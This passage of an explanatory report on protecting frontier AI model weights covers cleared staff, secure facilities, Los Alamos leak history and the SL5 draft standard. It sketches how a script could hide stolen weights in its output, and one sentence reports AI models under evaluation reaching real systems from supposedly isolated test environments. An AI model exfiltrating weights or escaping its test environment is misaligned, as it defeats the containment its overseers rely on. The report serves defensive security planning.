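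Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if an engineer supplied a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something harmful, the escort "would have no idea". He thought escorts were mainly there to stop engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, and to provide a record and a witness. He also thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

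Insight Global said it tested candidates' technical ability and trained them. Microsoft said it had other protections, including automated code reviews and a separate internal approval process for requests. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the escort system, considered the remaining risk minimal because of these controls and the audit logs. ProPublica found no confirmed attack through an escort but noted that such an attack would be hard to identify.

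NIST had already addressed a simpler version of this problem, recommending that anyone escorting uncleared maintenance workers on site be fully cleared and "technically qualified". Defense Department officials had suggested that Microsoft hire US citizens to maintain the cloud, but Crowley told ProPublica that this would have made the service too expensive for the government and that escorts were "the path of least resistance".

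The approval process did not expose the weakness. Microsoft's 125-page security plan of February 2025 mentioned escorts about two-thirds of the way through, according to ProPublica. Microsoft wrote that the escorts accompanied "non-screened personnel" but did not mention that these people could be foreigners working abroad. DISA accepted the plan. Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, which it paid to assess its compliance, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos denied that the payment influenced its work.

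### What Microsoft and the Pentagon changed

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds within days of the first report. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to the company, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, ProPublica reported. The letter was a warning, less serious than the formal notice that can lead to the end of a contract. The department does not appear to have published what the investigation found.

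New rules followed in September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). As ProPublica described them, they made three main changes:

- Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may work on the department's cloud systems.
- Escorts must be technically qualified in the code or system to which they give access.
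- Cloud companies must log who the escort and the engineer were, their countries of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

The rules kept the practice of escorting and allowed some foreign engineers to continue. Hegseth had earlier written that no foreign engineer should ever have access to the department's systems. His office later said that escorted foreigners might be an acceptable risk for some infrastructure work if they had view-only access. Microsoft had used a similar arrangement in its cloud for civilian agencies, and declined to tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts.

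### When clearance and expertise belong to different people

At Microsoft, the people who understood the commands were not permitted to type them, so they sent them to escorts who were. The escorts often could not judge the commands, and an escort who could not follow a script could only decide whether to trust the person who sent it. Amazon has a milder version of this problem in its classified regions, because its cleared operators are at least hired as engineers.

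A frontier lab could easily recreate the escort system. Suppose it allows 20 operators to reach its most valuable weights, and a researcher outside the group asks one of them to run a script that tests a new version of the model. The script has to read the weights, and a few extra lines could hide part of them in the results file that goes back to the researcher. If the operator cannot understand the code, the researcher controls what the machine does despite having no direct access to it.

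Detailed logs would help the lab investigate a theft but would not recover the stolen weights. To prevent the theft, the lab needs someone who can read the script and has the authority to refuse it. The lab could recruit operators with research experience, or let operators run only a small set of programs that specialists have already checked. Pre-checked programs would suit routine tests much better than new experiments, which need new code.

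Another option is to clear the experts. Under OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, cleared OpenAI engineers will support its models on classified networks, with safety researchers involved in oversight, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. These engineers should understand the models far better than an escort hired mainly for a clearance. But a small group cannot know every part of a large system. Erickson said that in Microsoft's cloud, only the people who worked on a service knew enough to repair it. When the cleared engineers don't know enough to fix a fault, they will still have to ask a colleague who is not allowed to see it.

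## Cleared staff and secure buildings: cost and waiting time

A lab that wanted to clear its own experts, instead of pairing them with escorts as Microsoft did, would need government investigations for its staff and accredited rooms for them to work in. The investigations are cheap, but employees of private companies who applied for a Top Secret clearance have recently waited about eight months on average. People who are not US citizens cannot get one.

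A lab also needs a government agency to sponsor it before its staff can get clearances. The sponsorship must be based on the staff's need for classified information for government work, and a lab's ordinary model weights are not classified. The government then assesses the company itself. Under the federal industrial security rules (eCFR), the company must appoint US citizens as its facility security officer and insider-threat official, and both of them and the senior manager need background investigations. Without a sponsor, a lab can only vet its staff privately, as the SL5 draft standard proposes.

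### From application to decision

The 2025 report *Personnel Security Clearances* by GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, describes the three phases of a new clearance: initiation, investigation and adjudication.

During initiation, the applicant gives fingerprints and completes a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and money. Mistakes delay the process. From April to June 2026, investigators sent back 2.9% of cases, which took an average of 12.5 days each to fix, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council is the group of senior officials in charge of reforming the system.

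DCSA, which also oversees contractors' classified systems, carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations. Its investigators check criminal and financial records, and for the higher clearances they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then reads the file and decides whether anything in it, such as heavy debt or close ties to a foreign government, makes the person too great a risk. Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph.

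The Energy Department calls its clearances Q and L. A Q clearance covers Top Secret information and the most sensitive Restricted Data, including nuclear weapon designs. An L clearance covers Secret information but only the lowest level of Restricted Data. The government's new investigation standards put Q in the same tier as Top Secret and L in the same tier as Secret, so a weapons scientist and an intelligence analyst go through much the same background check.

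Many people can start work before the final decision. Agencies make a preliminary determination from the form, fingerprints and quick record checks. In April to June 2026, this took 24 days for high-risk positions. About 80% of new workers start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting work does not in itself give new employees access to secrets, and they may spend months on unclassified work.

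### How long applicants wait

The government groups Secret clearances under Moderate Risk and Top Secret clearances under High Risk. Until recently, it published averages for only the fastest 90% of cases. The table combines the council's figures with figures for industry from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) and a later ClearanceJobs article.

| Group and period | Method | Secret or Moderate Risk | Top Secret or High Risk |
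|---|---|---|---|
| Government-wide, October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 92 days | 205 days |
| Industry, October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
| Government-wide, January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |
| Industry, mid-2026 | All cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Government target | | 40 days | 75 days |

The first two rows cover the same period and use the same method, so they suggest that contractors wait longer than the government's applicants as a whole. A lab's staff would be contractors. The rise for industry between late 2025 and mid-2026 is harder to interpret because the later figures include the slowest cases.

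Investigations have become much faster. On the old measure, DCSA's average for High Risk cases fell from 157 days in July–September 2025 to 67 days in April–June 2026. *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, a post on a job board's blog, even claimed that most hiring budgets written before 2026 "price a delay that no longer exists".

Contractors still face most of the delay. According to ClearanceJobs, the average Top Secret case in industry took 20 days to initiate, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. Jones's *What DCSA Actually Does* reports that High Risk cases across the government took 220 days in July to September 2025, with 168 spent on investigation and 40 on adjudication. The two groups differ, but the longest stage for a lab's staff now appears to be adjudication rather than investigation.

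Older figures may be unreliable. GAO checked data from seven agencies for April to June 2024 and found that 86% of the timeliness statistics were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that made the process look faster than it was. Officials changed the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards, so comparisons with earlier years may be misleading.

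### Fees, backlog and reform

From October 2026, a Top Secret-level investigation costs an agency outside the Defense Department $5,890, and a Secret-level one costs $455, according to DCSA's price list (2025). Defense Department agencies pay $6,240 and $735 because their prices include adjudication. DCSA bills the sponsoring agency, and whether the lab ends up paying depends on its contract.

An agency can pay about 8% more for priority handling of a Top Secret-level case. Even if priority handling halved the 97-day investigation, the average contractor would still wait about 195 days.

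The backlog fell sharply in 2025 and then began to grow again in 2026. DCSA had about 117,000 pending cases at the end of 2025, 56% fewer than in January, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026). For April to June 2026, the council published 121,000 in its main report and more than 152,000 in the supplement. It did not reconcile the two figures, but both were higher than at the start of the year. The council attributed the increase to new requests from the military and other agencies and to follow-up work on people who already had clearances. A lab's wait would depend on this backlog, but its 560 applicants would add less than half a percent to either figure.

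The current reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0, began in 2018. It replaces five levels of investigation with three, introduces a simpler questionnaire, and automates the adjudication of easy cases. DCSA has also started using AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quoted an official who said AI makes "little tiny decisions" and then passes them to a human. A faster check helps an applicant little if the file then waits four months for an adjudicator, even though a cut from months to hours sounds large next to the industry average of 243 days.

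Much of the reform depends on a computer system that is years late. According to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*, a GAO director told Congress that the Defense Department first planned to finish the system in 2019 and now expects to finish it in fiscal year 2027 or 2028. She considered even the latest schedule unreliable.

### Checks after approval

Clearance holders used to go through a new investigation at fixed intervals, such as every five years. DCSA stopped offering these at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Under continuous vetting, which has replaced them, computers search criminal, financial and other records for new information about each person, and security staff review any alerts.

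The service costs agencies outside the Defense Department $83.40 a year per person. A security officer can now learn quickly of an arrest that once might have stayed hidden for years. But someone must investigate each alert, and the backlog rose from 9,000 to 27,000 cases in one quarter of 2026.

An unresolved alert can delay a project as well as the person involved. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors told DCSA that staff with unresolved alerts were still working in trusted positions but could not move to a new contract or programme. The contractors had no reliable estimate of when DCSA would resolve the alerts. This could be a recurring nuisance at a frontier lab, where researchers often change projects.

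Moving a cleared person is otherwise fast. Within the Defense Department, accepting an existing clearance takes about two days. Employers therefore have a strong reason to compete for people who are already cleared, and to pay them more. If an operator costs a company $200,000 a year, paying that operator to wait 243 days for a clearance costs about $133,000. For about the same amount, the company could pay a cleared operator 13% more for five years. The premium is the worse deal if the new recruit can do useful work while waiting, or if the cleared operator soon leaves for a better offer.

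### Researchers who are not citizens

"Non-U.S. citizens do not qualify for a security clearance," according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. The rule excludes permanent residents, who can usually apply for citizenship only after five years.

The one narrow exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which can give a foreign researcher whose skills the government needs access to information no higher than Secret for one named project. The company must first obtain an export licence or an official decision that the government may disclose the information. The researcher then goes through a Top Secret-level investigation, despite the Secret limit, and loses access when the project ends. The authorization might help a lab bring in one specialist, but it would be a poor way to staff a research department.

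The number of researchers the rule would exclude is uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cited an estimate from the think tank MacroPolo that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers (roughly the top 20%) are originally from China. The estimate classifies researchers by where they took their first degree, so it includes people who have since become US citizens and can apply for a clearance, and leaves out foreigners who studied in the United States as undergraduates. It shows how international the field is, but not what share of US lab staff lack US citizenship.

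A lab can calculate the effect on recruitment from the share of its researchers who are not citizens. If that share were 40%, the lab would need a pool of about 833 researchers to find 500 who were eligible to apply for a clearance. Some of those 500 would be unwilling to go through the process or would fail it.

Naturalised citizens may also face a slower check, especially if they have relatives abroad or have recently lived there. Investigators may struggle to verify someone's past in a country whose government will not cooperate, though the extra fee for international coverage is only $990.

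A lab that vets its staff privately cannot simply copy the citizenship rule, because US law generally forbids employers from reserving jobs for citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

### Inside a SCIF

A SCIF can be a single room, a floor or a whole building. Its walls have to run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, because an intruder could climb over a partition that stopped at the ceiling tiles. Builders also fit barriers in large air ducts to keep intruders out. Doors need approved locks and access controls, and guards must respond quickly to alarms when the SCIF is empty. Soundproofing keeps people in the corridor from overhearing conversations inside.

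Computers also give off faint radio signals, which an eavesdropper with good equipment may be able to read from outside. The official who accredits the room may order countermeasures, such as metal shielding in the walls and filters on power lines, if the equipment, the location and the local threat justify them. Thiergart and colleagues would require shielded cabinets for the machines that process a lab's most valuable weights, and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time.

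Staff must leave phones, smart watches and fitness trackers outside the secure area, so researchers who normally approve logins on a phone need another method. To look up a public paper, they need a separate computer connected to the internet.

The cost of building a secure room depends on the amount of shielding, the number of doors and whether the builder is converting an old office or starting from scratch. Accreditation adds time because an official has to inspect the finished room. If the lab clears its staff before the room is ready, they will have nowhere to read classified material, so it makes sense to start the clearances and the building project together. It also makes sense to get the design approved before construction, because changing a finished wall is slow and expensive.

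### A second team at all hours

Engineers cannot repair an isolated system from home, so an operator that wants a quick response at night needs people already on site.

A year has 8,760 hours. After holidays, sickness and training, one employee works about 1,800 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes roughly five people. Requiring two people to be present at all times doubles this to ten. The NSA adopted a similar rule for sensitive tasks after Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013. Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer after the leak, described the change to AI Frontiers.

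The isolated network also needs its own administrators and hardware technicians, like those in Amazon's classified regions, and staff to handle transfers and reviews. A lab can save money by running transfers only during office hours, but then a researcher who finds a missing software package on Friday evening has to wait until Monday.

### The cost of 500 researchers and 60 operators

Suppose a lab finds a government sponsor and wants 500 researchers and 60 operators to work in a secure building. They are all US citizens with no clearance, and they all need one at Top Secret level. Each researcher costs the lab $500,000 a year and each operator $200,000, including benefits.

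The 60 operators can fill 12 one-person posts around the clock, or six two-person posts. Only 12 are on site at any time, so the lab needs room for 512 people. At 150 square feet each, that is 76,800 square feet, excluding the data centre.

The fees and waiting time below are the official figures given above. The pay, floor space and building price are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
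| Investigations | 560 × $5,890 | $3.3 million, once |
| Continuous vetting | 560 × $83.40 | $47,000 a year |
| Pay while waiting, if nobody can do useful work | $262 million × 243/365 | $174.4 million, once |
| Pay while waiting, if staff lose a quarter of their output | One quarter of the above | $43.6 million, once |
| Secure offices | 76,800 sq ft × $1,000 | $76.8 million, once |
| Operators for round-the-clock posts | 60 × $200,000 | $12 million a year |

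If nobody can do useful work before approval, idle pay is the largest cost unless the building costs more than $2,270 per square foot. It comes to about 53 times the investigation fees. The lab would probably lose less than that, because researchers can work on less sensitive projects while they wait. If they lose only a quarter of their output, the building becomes the larger cost above about $570 per square foot.

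In either case, the fees are small compared with idle pay, meaning wages for unproductive time during the wait. Idle pay would fall to the level of the fees only if staff remained about 98% productive while they waited.

Some of the waiting cost recurs every year because staff who leave have to be replaced. If 15% leave each year, the lab has to clear 84 replacements, which costs about $0.5 million in fees and up to $26.2 million in idle pay. A 10% pay rise for everyone working inside, to make up for the restrictions, would also cost $26.2 million a year. Salaries may not be enough to keep people who dislike the conditions. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead.

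The easiest way to cut these costs is to have fewer people work in the SCIF. Nevo told the same publication that SL5 would not require a whole organisation to work in one, since most of a lab's work does not need direct access to the full weights. With 50 researchers instead of 500, the fees fall to about $0.6 million, idle pay to at most $24.6 million, and the cost of the offices to $9.3 million. The lab still needs 60 operators if it wants the same posts filled day and night. They cost $12 million a year, which would exceed the total idle pay after just over two years.

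## Leaks and failures on isolated networks

Cleared staff and secure buildings are expensive, so it matters how much protection they have provided. Los Alamos has the longest public record of failures. It had four scandals over classified data between 1999 and 2006, and no outsider is known to have broken in over a network in any of them.

### Weapons codes on tape, 1999

In 1999 federal investigators found that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist in the weapons design division at Los Alamos, had copied computer codes for simulating nuclear weapons onto portable tapes. He had made most of the copies in 1993 and 1994 and another in 1997, so the earliest had gone unnoticed for about six years. Investigators never found several of the tapes, which Lee said he had thrown away. Prosecutors brought 59 charges but did not show that he had given secrets to anyone. In 2000, after nine months in jail, he pleaded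 guilty to one count of mishandling classified information.

The laboratory had an isolated network for at least part of this time. In *Prepared Statement of Dr. John C. Browne* (2000), the laboratory's director told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had completely isolated its classified computing about six years earlier. Isolation could not stop Lee, because his job gave him access to the codes.

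Afterwards, Los Alamos largely stopped using the same computers for classified and unclassified work. The energy secretary also ordered the weapons laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified files to unclassified devices, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*. Los Alamos had still not fully carried out that order in 2006.

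### Hard drives behind a photocopier, 2000

In the next case, two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, went missing from their vault. They belonged to a team whose job was to disable a terrorist's nuclear device, and held information that could help someone design a weapon. Staff noticed the drives were missing on 7 May 2000 and found them on 16 June behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside the division's secure area.

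Baker and Hamilton (2000) reviewed the case for the president in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*. They concluded that the drives had been missing for at least six weeks and quite possibly five months. They could not say who had taken the drives, whether the drives had left the building, or whether anyone had copied them. To avoid disturbing the criminal investigation, they did not interview the people who might have been involved.

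Staff should have reported the loss within eight hours, but senior managers did not hear about it for more than three weeks. Management rejected some employees' argument that the drives did not count as missing until staff had checked whether another laboratory had borrowed them for an exercise.

The laboratory also had no record of who had entered the vault during the working day. To save money, the government had stopped requiring an auditable inventory of Secret nuclear weapons documents in 1992. Browne estimated that restoring an inventory for the laboratory's roughly six million classified items would cost at least $60 million, then about $25 million a year.

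He chose a cheaper approach. Staff put bar codes on about 65,000 portable storage devices and began logging everyone who entered or left the laboratory's 96 vaults. The laboratory also cut the number of people who could enter the weapons design area unescorted from about 1,300 to 600.

Baker and Hamilton were more worried about the effect on the laboratory's work. Some employees could not run programs they needed because these took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. One employee described the mood as "Zero infractions, zero tolerance, zero work, zero IQ." Another claimed that the emphasis on punishment had driven away half the computing scientists in three years.

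These comments came from two meetings with staff during a bitter period, so they do not measure how many people left or how much work stopped. But the reviewers took seriously the danger that frightened employees would hide mistakes, and recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy.

### The 2004 stand-down

On 7 July 2004 Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. On 16 July Peter Nanos, the retired vice admiral who had succeeded Browne, suspended almost all work at the laboratory.

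This stand-down lasted 315 days, although most people returned to normal work much sooner. The laboratory and its federal overseers sorted 384 activities by risk and restarted the safest ones first. The dates below come from GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

| Risk | Activities | Typical work | All approved to resume by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | 18 August 2004 (33 days) |
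| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | 16 December 2004 (153 days) |
| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified removable media | 27 May 2005 (315 days) |

The suspension extended well beyond the people who handled secrets. Rankin's *Los Alamos science on hold* reported that it stopped gene sequencing and climate modelling and closed the cafeterias. Managers exempted some critical work, including emergency response training and key weapons tests.

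Los Alamos scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September, though the supercomputers stayed on and Livermore could still use them. The head of simulation said his programme missed three of its 13 milestones for the year. His staff later caught up by working overtime and putting off longer-term work.

To restart a moderate-risk or high-risk activity, a team had to assess itself, fix any urgent problems and satisfy a review board. The teams found 430 problems that they had to fix before restarting and 3,047 that could wait.

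The missing disks had never existed. Employees had entered inventory numbers for disks that nobody made, and later falsified records to cover up the error. Nanos fired two people who had signed an inventory sheet without doing the inventory, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. The laboratory said it might have solved the mystery quickly if the two had told the truth.

In mid-August 2004, the press reported that the disks had never existed. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico called the alarm a possible "false positive", according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The Energy Department confirmed in January 2005 that there were no disks. By then the laboratory was also dealing with the thousands of other problems its teams had found, so the stand-down continued for another four months.

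The department still punished the University of California, which ran Los Alamos. CBS News reported that the department cut the university's management fee for the year by about two-thirds from a possible $8.7 million. NNSA called this the largest fee reduction ever imposed on a national laboratory.

### What the stand-down cost

Los Alamos estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million, while NNSA gave an upper bound of $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time employees spent on the stand-down.

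The gap comes mainly from how each side counted partly closed units. In GAO's example, a unit with daily labour costs of $10,000 spends 40% of its time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. Los Alamos would count a loss of $6,000 a day once the low-risk work resumed, and $1,000 a day once the moderate-risk work resumed too. NNSA would count the full $10,000 a day until all the work had resumed.

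NNSA therefore overstated the cost, as its own officials acknowledged. Los Alamos understated it by leaving out support services that had reopened but were serving closed programmes. Including them would have raised its estimate to about $155 million. Neither separately estimated the later cost of delayed projects.

Los Alamos had operating costs of about $2 billion in fiscal year 2004, so the two estimates equal a loss of 22 to 68 days of the whole laboratory's spending.

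Some of the delays show how much the weapons complex depended on removable media:

- Livermore was due to take over the monitoring of detonators for one warhead, but Los Alamos could not send it the detonators or the historical data. The work probably slipped by a year.
- Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, could not get data for its safety studies. They ran about three months late for one weapon and six months late for another.
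- A plant to dispose of surplus plutonium lost $14 million to delays, by NNSA's estimate.

Almost all the affected programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005, according to their managers. They caught up partly by cancelling less important tests and leaving scientists less time to analyse results, which would have made a surprising result harder to deal with.

The disks account for only part of the cost, because Nanos was also responding to the laser injury and to a rise in reported safety, security and environmental incidents, from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004.

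The Energy Department's other sites are a better guide to what a narrower response costs. On 23 July the deputy energy secretary told them to stop work with their most sensitive removable media until they had counted it. Almost all of them resumed within six weeks, and together the sites reported costs of $13.2 million. Most of these figures were estimates, but they suggest that a frontier lab could investigate a missing drive for far less than Los Alamos spent if it could stop work only for the people and machines involved.

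### How staff reacted

Nanos blamed "cowboys" who thought the rules did not apply to them, and warned that the laboratory's survival was at stake. He suspended 23 employees, 19 of them over the disks. Physics Today reported that scientists were sombre but cooperative. Robert Reinovsky, a programme manager, called the reviews and training "a slightly bitter pill" and said staff were happy to have a say.

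This was an impression from the first weeks of the stand-down. Employees later criticised Nanos openly on a blog, and he left in May 2005. It is hard to know how many people the stand-down drove away, because the coming change of contractor gave staff another reason to leave.

The fear of punishment that Baker and Hamilton had described persisted. Betty Gunther, a union official with 22 years at the laboratory, said people did not report missing items because they feared their managers and the press, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned*. She added the items usually turned up.

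The safe that supposedly held the disks was also a problem. It stood in a hallway near a soft-drink machine, out of its custodian's sight. Eleven people had the combination and used the safe on an honour system. The laboratory had logged entries to its vaults since 2000, but evidently had no comparable control over this safe.

### Documents in a trailer, 2006

On 17 October 2006, police answered a call to a trailer in Los Alamos and found classified documents during a search. The trailer's owner, a 22-year-old woman, had worked as an archivist for a subcontractor of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Her job was to scan classified documents inside a vault-type room, so she had permission to be there and to read them.

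The Office of Inspector General reported that the police had seized several hundred printed pages and a flash drive containing classified files. The Los Angeles Times' *Breach at lab called significant* listed 228 double-sided printed documents and 408 electronic ones, based on a summary obtained by a watchdog group, which the newspaper could confirm only in part. Her lawyer said she had not known how significant the information was.

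The scanning project ran from September 2005 to August 2006. If she took the files while working on it, they were outside the laboratory for at least 47 days, and perhaps for more than a year. The laboratory learned of the theft only because of an unrelated police matter.

After interviewing more than 80 people, the inspectors concluded that she appeared to have knowingly ignored her training. They also blamed the laboratory for giving her more access than her job required and for not applying the copying controls ordered in 1999. The department had never written that order into its general computer security policy.

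Supervision was weak too. In the parts of the laboratory that answered a survey, 62% of the people responsible for computer security might have been checking their own work. The federal site office had the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees to review the laboratory's systems, and these employees did not have time to see the systems in person.

A separate federal team normally inspected Los Alamos's classified systems every two years but had not done so for about four. Its officials attributed much of the delay to the 2004 stand-down, a suspension meant to improve security. The delayed inspection might have found the weakness.

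In June 2006, a consortium that included the University of California had taken over the laboratory, which the university alone had run since the 1940s. After the theft, the new managers said they had blocked nearly all the remaining ways to copy files and had ordered staff to hand in their flash drives. The inspectors did not have time to confirm this.

### Two cases outside Los Alamos

In 2008 malicious software spread through US military networks, including SIPRNet, after entering on a flash drive. Analysts discovered the infection that autumn. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed the details in 2010 and blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but the public accounts do not establish how long the infection had been there or whether any secrets got out.

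That November the Defense Department banned removable drives, and it relaxed the ban in February 2010. Around that time Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, carried hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents out of a secure facility in Iraq on discs. The ban had not stopped someone with authorised access from using removable media.

In the other case, Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified intelligence in online chat groups for more than a year before his arrest in April 2023. He helped maintain computer systems and held a TS/SCI clearance, but he read reports unrelated to his job. Colleagues noticed and some warned him, but they did not tell security officials everything they knew. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and the Defense Department tightened its checks on who had access to Top Secret material. A judge sentenced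 Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

### How secrets got past the isolation

The 2004 case does not appear in this table because nothing was lost.

| Case | Who was responsible | Route | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons codes, 1999 | Cleared scientist | Tapes | Federal investigation |
| Hard drives, 2000 | Unknown | Portable drives | Staff found them missing |
| Trailer, 2006 | Subcontractor's employee | Flash drive and paper | Police call to a home |
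| Military networks, 2008 | Foreign intelligence agency, according to Lynn | Flash drive | Military analysts |
| Intelligence reports, 2023 | Cleared airman | Paper and retyped text | Documents spread online |

Removable media were involved in four of the five cases. In at least three, the person responsible had permission to see classified material. Only the 2008 case involved hostile software, and someone still had to carry it in.

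Isolation probably explains part of this pattern. An outsider who cannot reach a network has to recruit an employee or get a device into the building, which is harder and riskier than attacking from abroad. The cases therefore show that the remaining danger comes mostly from people who are allowed inside, not that air gaps are useless.

The public record may also understate how common network attacks are. Police can find a stack of papers in a trailer, but a skilled intelligence agency that broke into a classified network might leave no obvious sign. Even if the government discovered the intrusion, it might keep it secret.

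An isolated network can also have an unintended connection. In 2026, configuration mistakes let AI models undergoing evaluation reach real systems from test environments that their operators had thought were isolated.

### Whether the new controls worked

Los Alamos made most progress in reducing its removable media. It had more than 80,000 pieces in late 2003, and by March 2005 staff had cut this to 20,000 by moving data onto the classified network and destroying the old media. Officials hoped to get below 5,000. This left far fewer items to lose, but it also put more information in one place, where an authorised user might be able to reach more of it.

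Staff moved the remaining media into 20 central libraries, each run by security specialists who counted every item daily. NNSA allowed weekly counts from February 2005. The archivist worked in a room that contained a media library, but counts cover only the items in a library's inventory, so they offer little protection against someone who makes a new copy.

Workstations with no way to connect a drive deal with that problem more directly. Los Alamos was already planning to eliminate removable media over several years, but in November 2006 an official told the Los Angeles Times that staff still had considerable ability to copy files. Because the programme was unfinished, the theft is weak evidence about whether such workstations work. A site that adopts them still needs a few machines that can write media for approved transfers, and it has to guard those especially well.

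Logging helps investigators work out who was in a room, and it may deter a thief who knows about it. Otherwise it prevents little unless somebody reads the logs in time. Two-person rules, which Baker and Hamilton suggested in 2000, can stop a theft as it happens. But in 2006 the archivist's nearby colleagues told inspectors that she could have printed documents without their noticing. The second person has to be watching the work and able to understand it, as the Defense Department learned from Microsoft's escorts.

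No public record shows that any of these measures has prevented a theft. Known thefts are so rare that a few years without one is weak evidence that the measures work. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) still identified a need for long-term strategies to improve security there.

Official inspections are also a poor guide. Between 1994 and mid-2000, 19 Energy Department inspections covered the laboratory's vaults and produced two findings, neither related to the loss of the hard drives. In late 1999 the department gave Los Alamos its highest security rating. About five months later, staff discovered that the drives were missing.

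## The SL5 draft standard: classified practice rewritten for AI labs

In most known leaks from isolated networks, someone with permission to see the secrets carried them out. A frontier lab that isolated its model weights would run the same risk with its own staff. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard that adapts the rules for classified systems to AI labs. Under their design, a lab does its research on an air-gapped network and keeps its most valuable weights in a smaller, stricter network inside it, called a weight enclave.

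### The task force and its aim

The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 and is part of a US nonprofit, the Institute for Security and Technology. They posted version 0.1 of the draft on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. The task force also builds prototypes and advises labs, according to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* (2026), so it has an interest in labs adopting the standard.

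Security staff from two frontier labs helped with the draft. The acknowledgements name Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, along with three of Clinton's colleagues. They also name Vijay Bolina, a former security chief at Google DeepMind, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Nobody on the list works for Meta or xAI, but the list was unfinished. The task force notes that the people named do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

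The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to reach it within six months of deciding to. It does not expect them to reach it now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months for the switch. Labs were far from SL5 when the work began. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though she stressed that this was her own estimate.

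Version 0.1 therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a system for vetting staff. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps a control's original text and adds to it. For example, NIST tells organisations to require two people to approve sensitive actions, and lets each organisation choose which actions. The overlay adds that labs should concentrate on actions involving their most valuable weights or the keys that protect them, and that one of the two people must have passed the strictest vetting.

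The overlay shows a lab that already follows NIST's catalogue what else it would have to do. But a lab that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still fall short of SL5, because the draft leaves out many controls that SL5 would need. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's rules for Secret clouds.

### The attacker and the lab it has in mind

Thiergart and colleagues use RAND's description of the attacker: the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also covers both capable states and sophisticated insiders.

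The draft standard is mainly intended for a lab close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. This assumption lets them ban all outside connections. Because the SL5 network has no customers, the standard also avoids the difficulty that led RAND to exempt production use from full isolation.

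To sell access to a protected model, a lab would have to put a copy of the weights somewhere less protected. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference (running a trained model to get answers) could continue at SL5 at all.

### One network inside another

Each lab decides which of its models need this protection, and the draft calls these covered models. The SL5 network around them can span several sites, such as a data centre in one state and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted lines. Traffic on each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device does not expose it.

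A weight enclave must fit in a single facility and contains only the machines that handle covered weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe enclaves as air-gapped, but programs and requests enter, and answers leave, over network connections. Strictly speaking, the air gap surrounds the whole SL5 network, and the enclave depends on controlled links.

| Zone | Work that happens there | Rules for code |
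|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Training, fine-tuning and running covered models, and studying their internal workings | Only tested programs with an approved digital signature, and no interactive coding |
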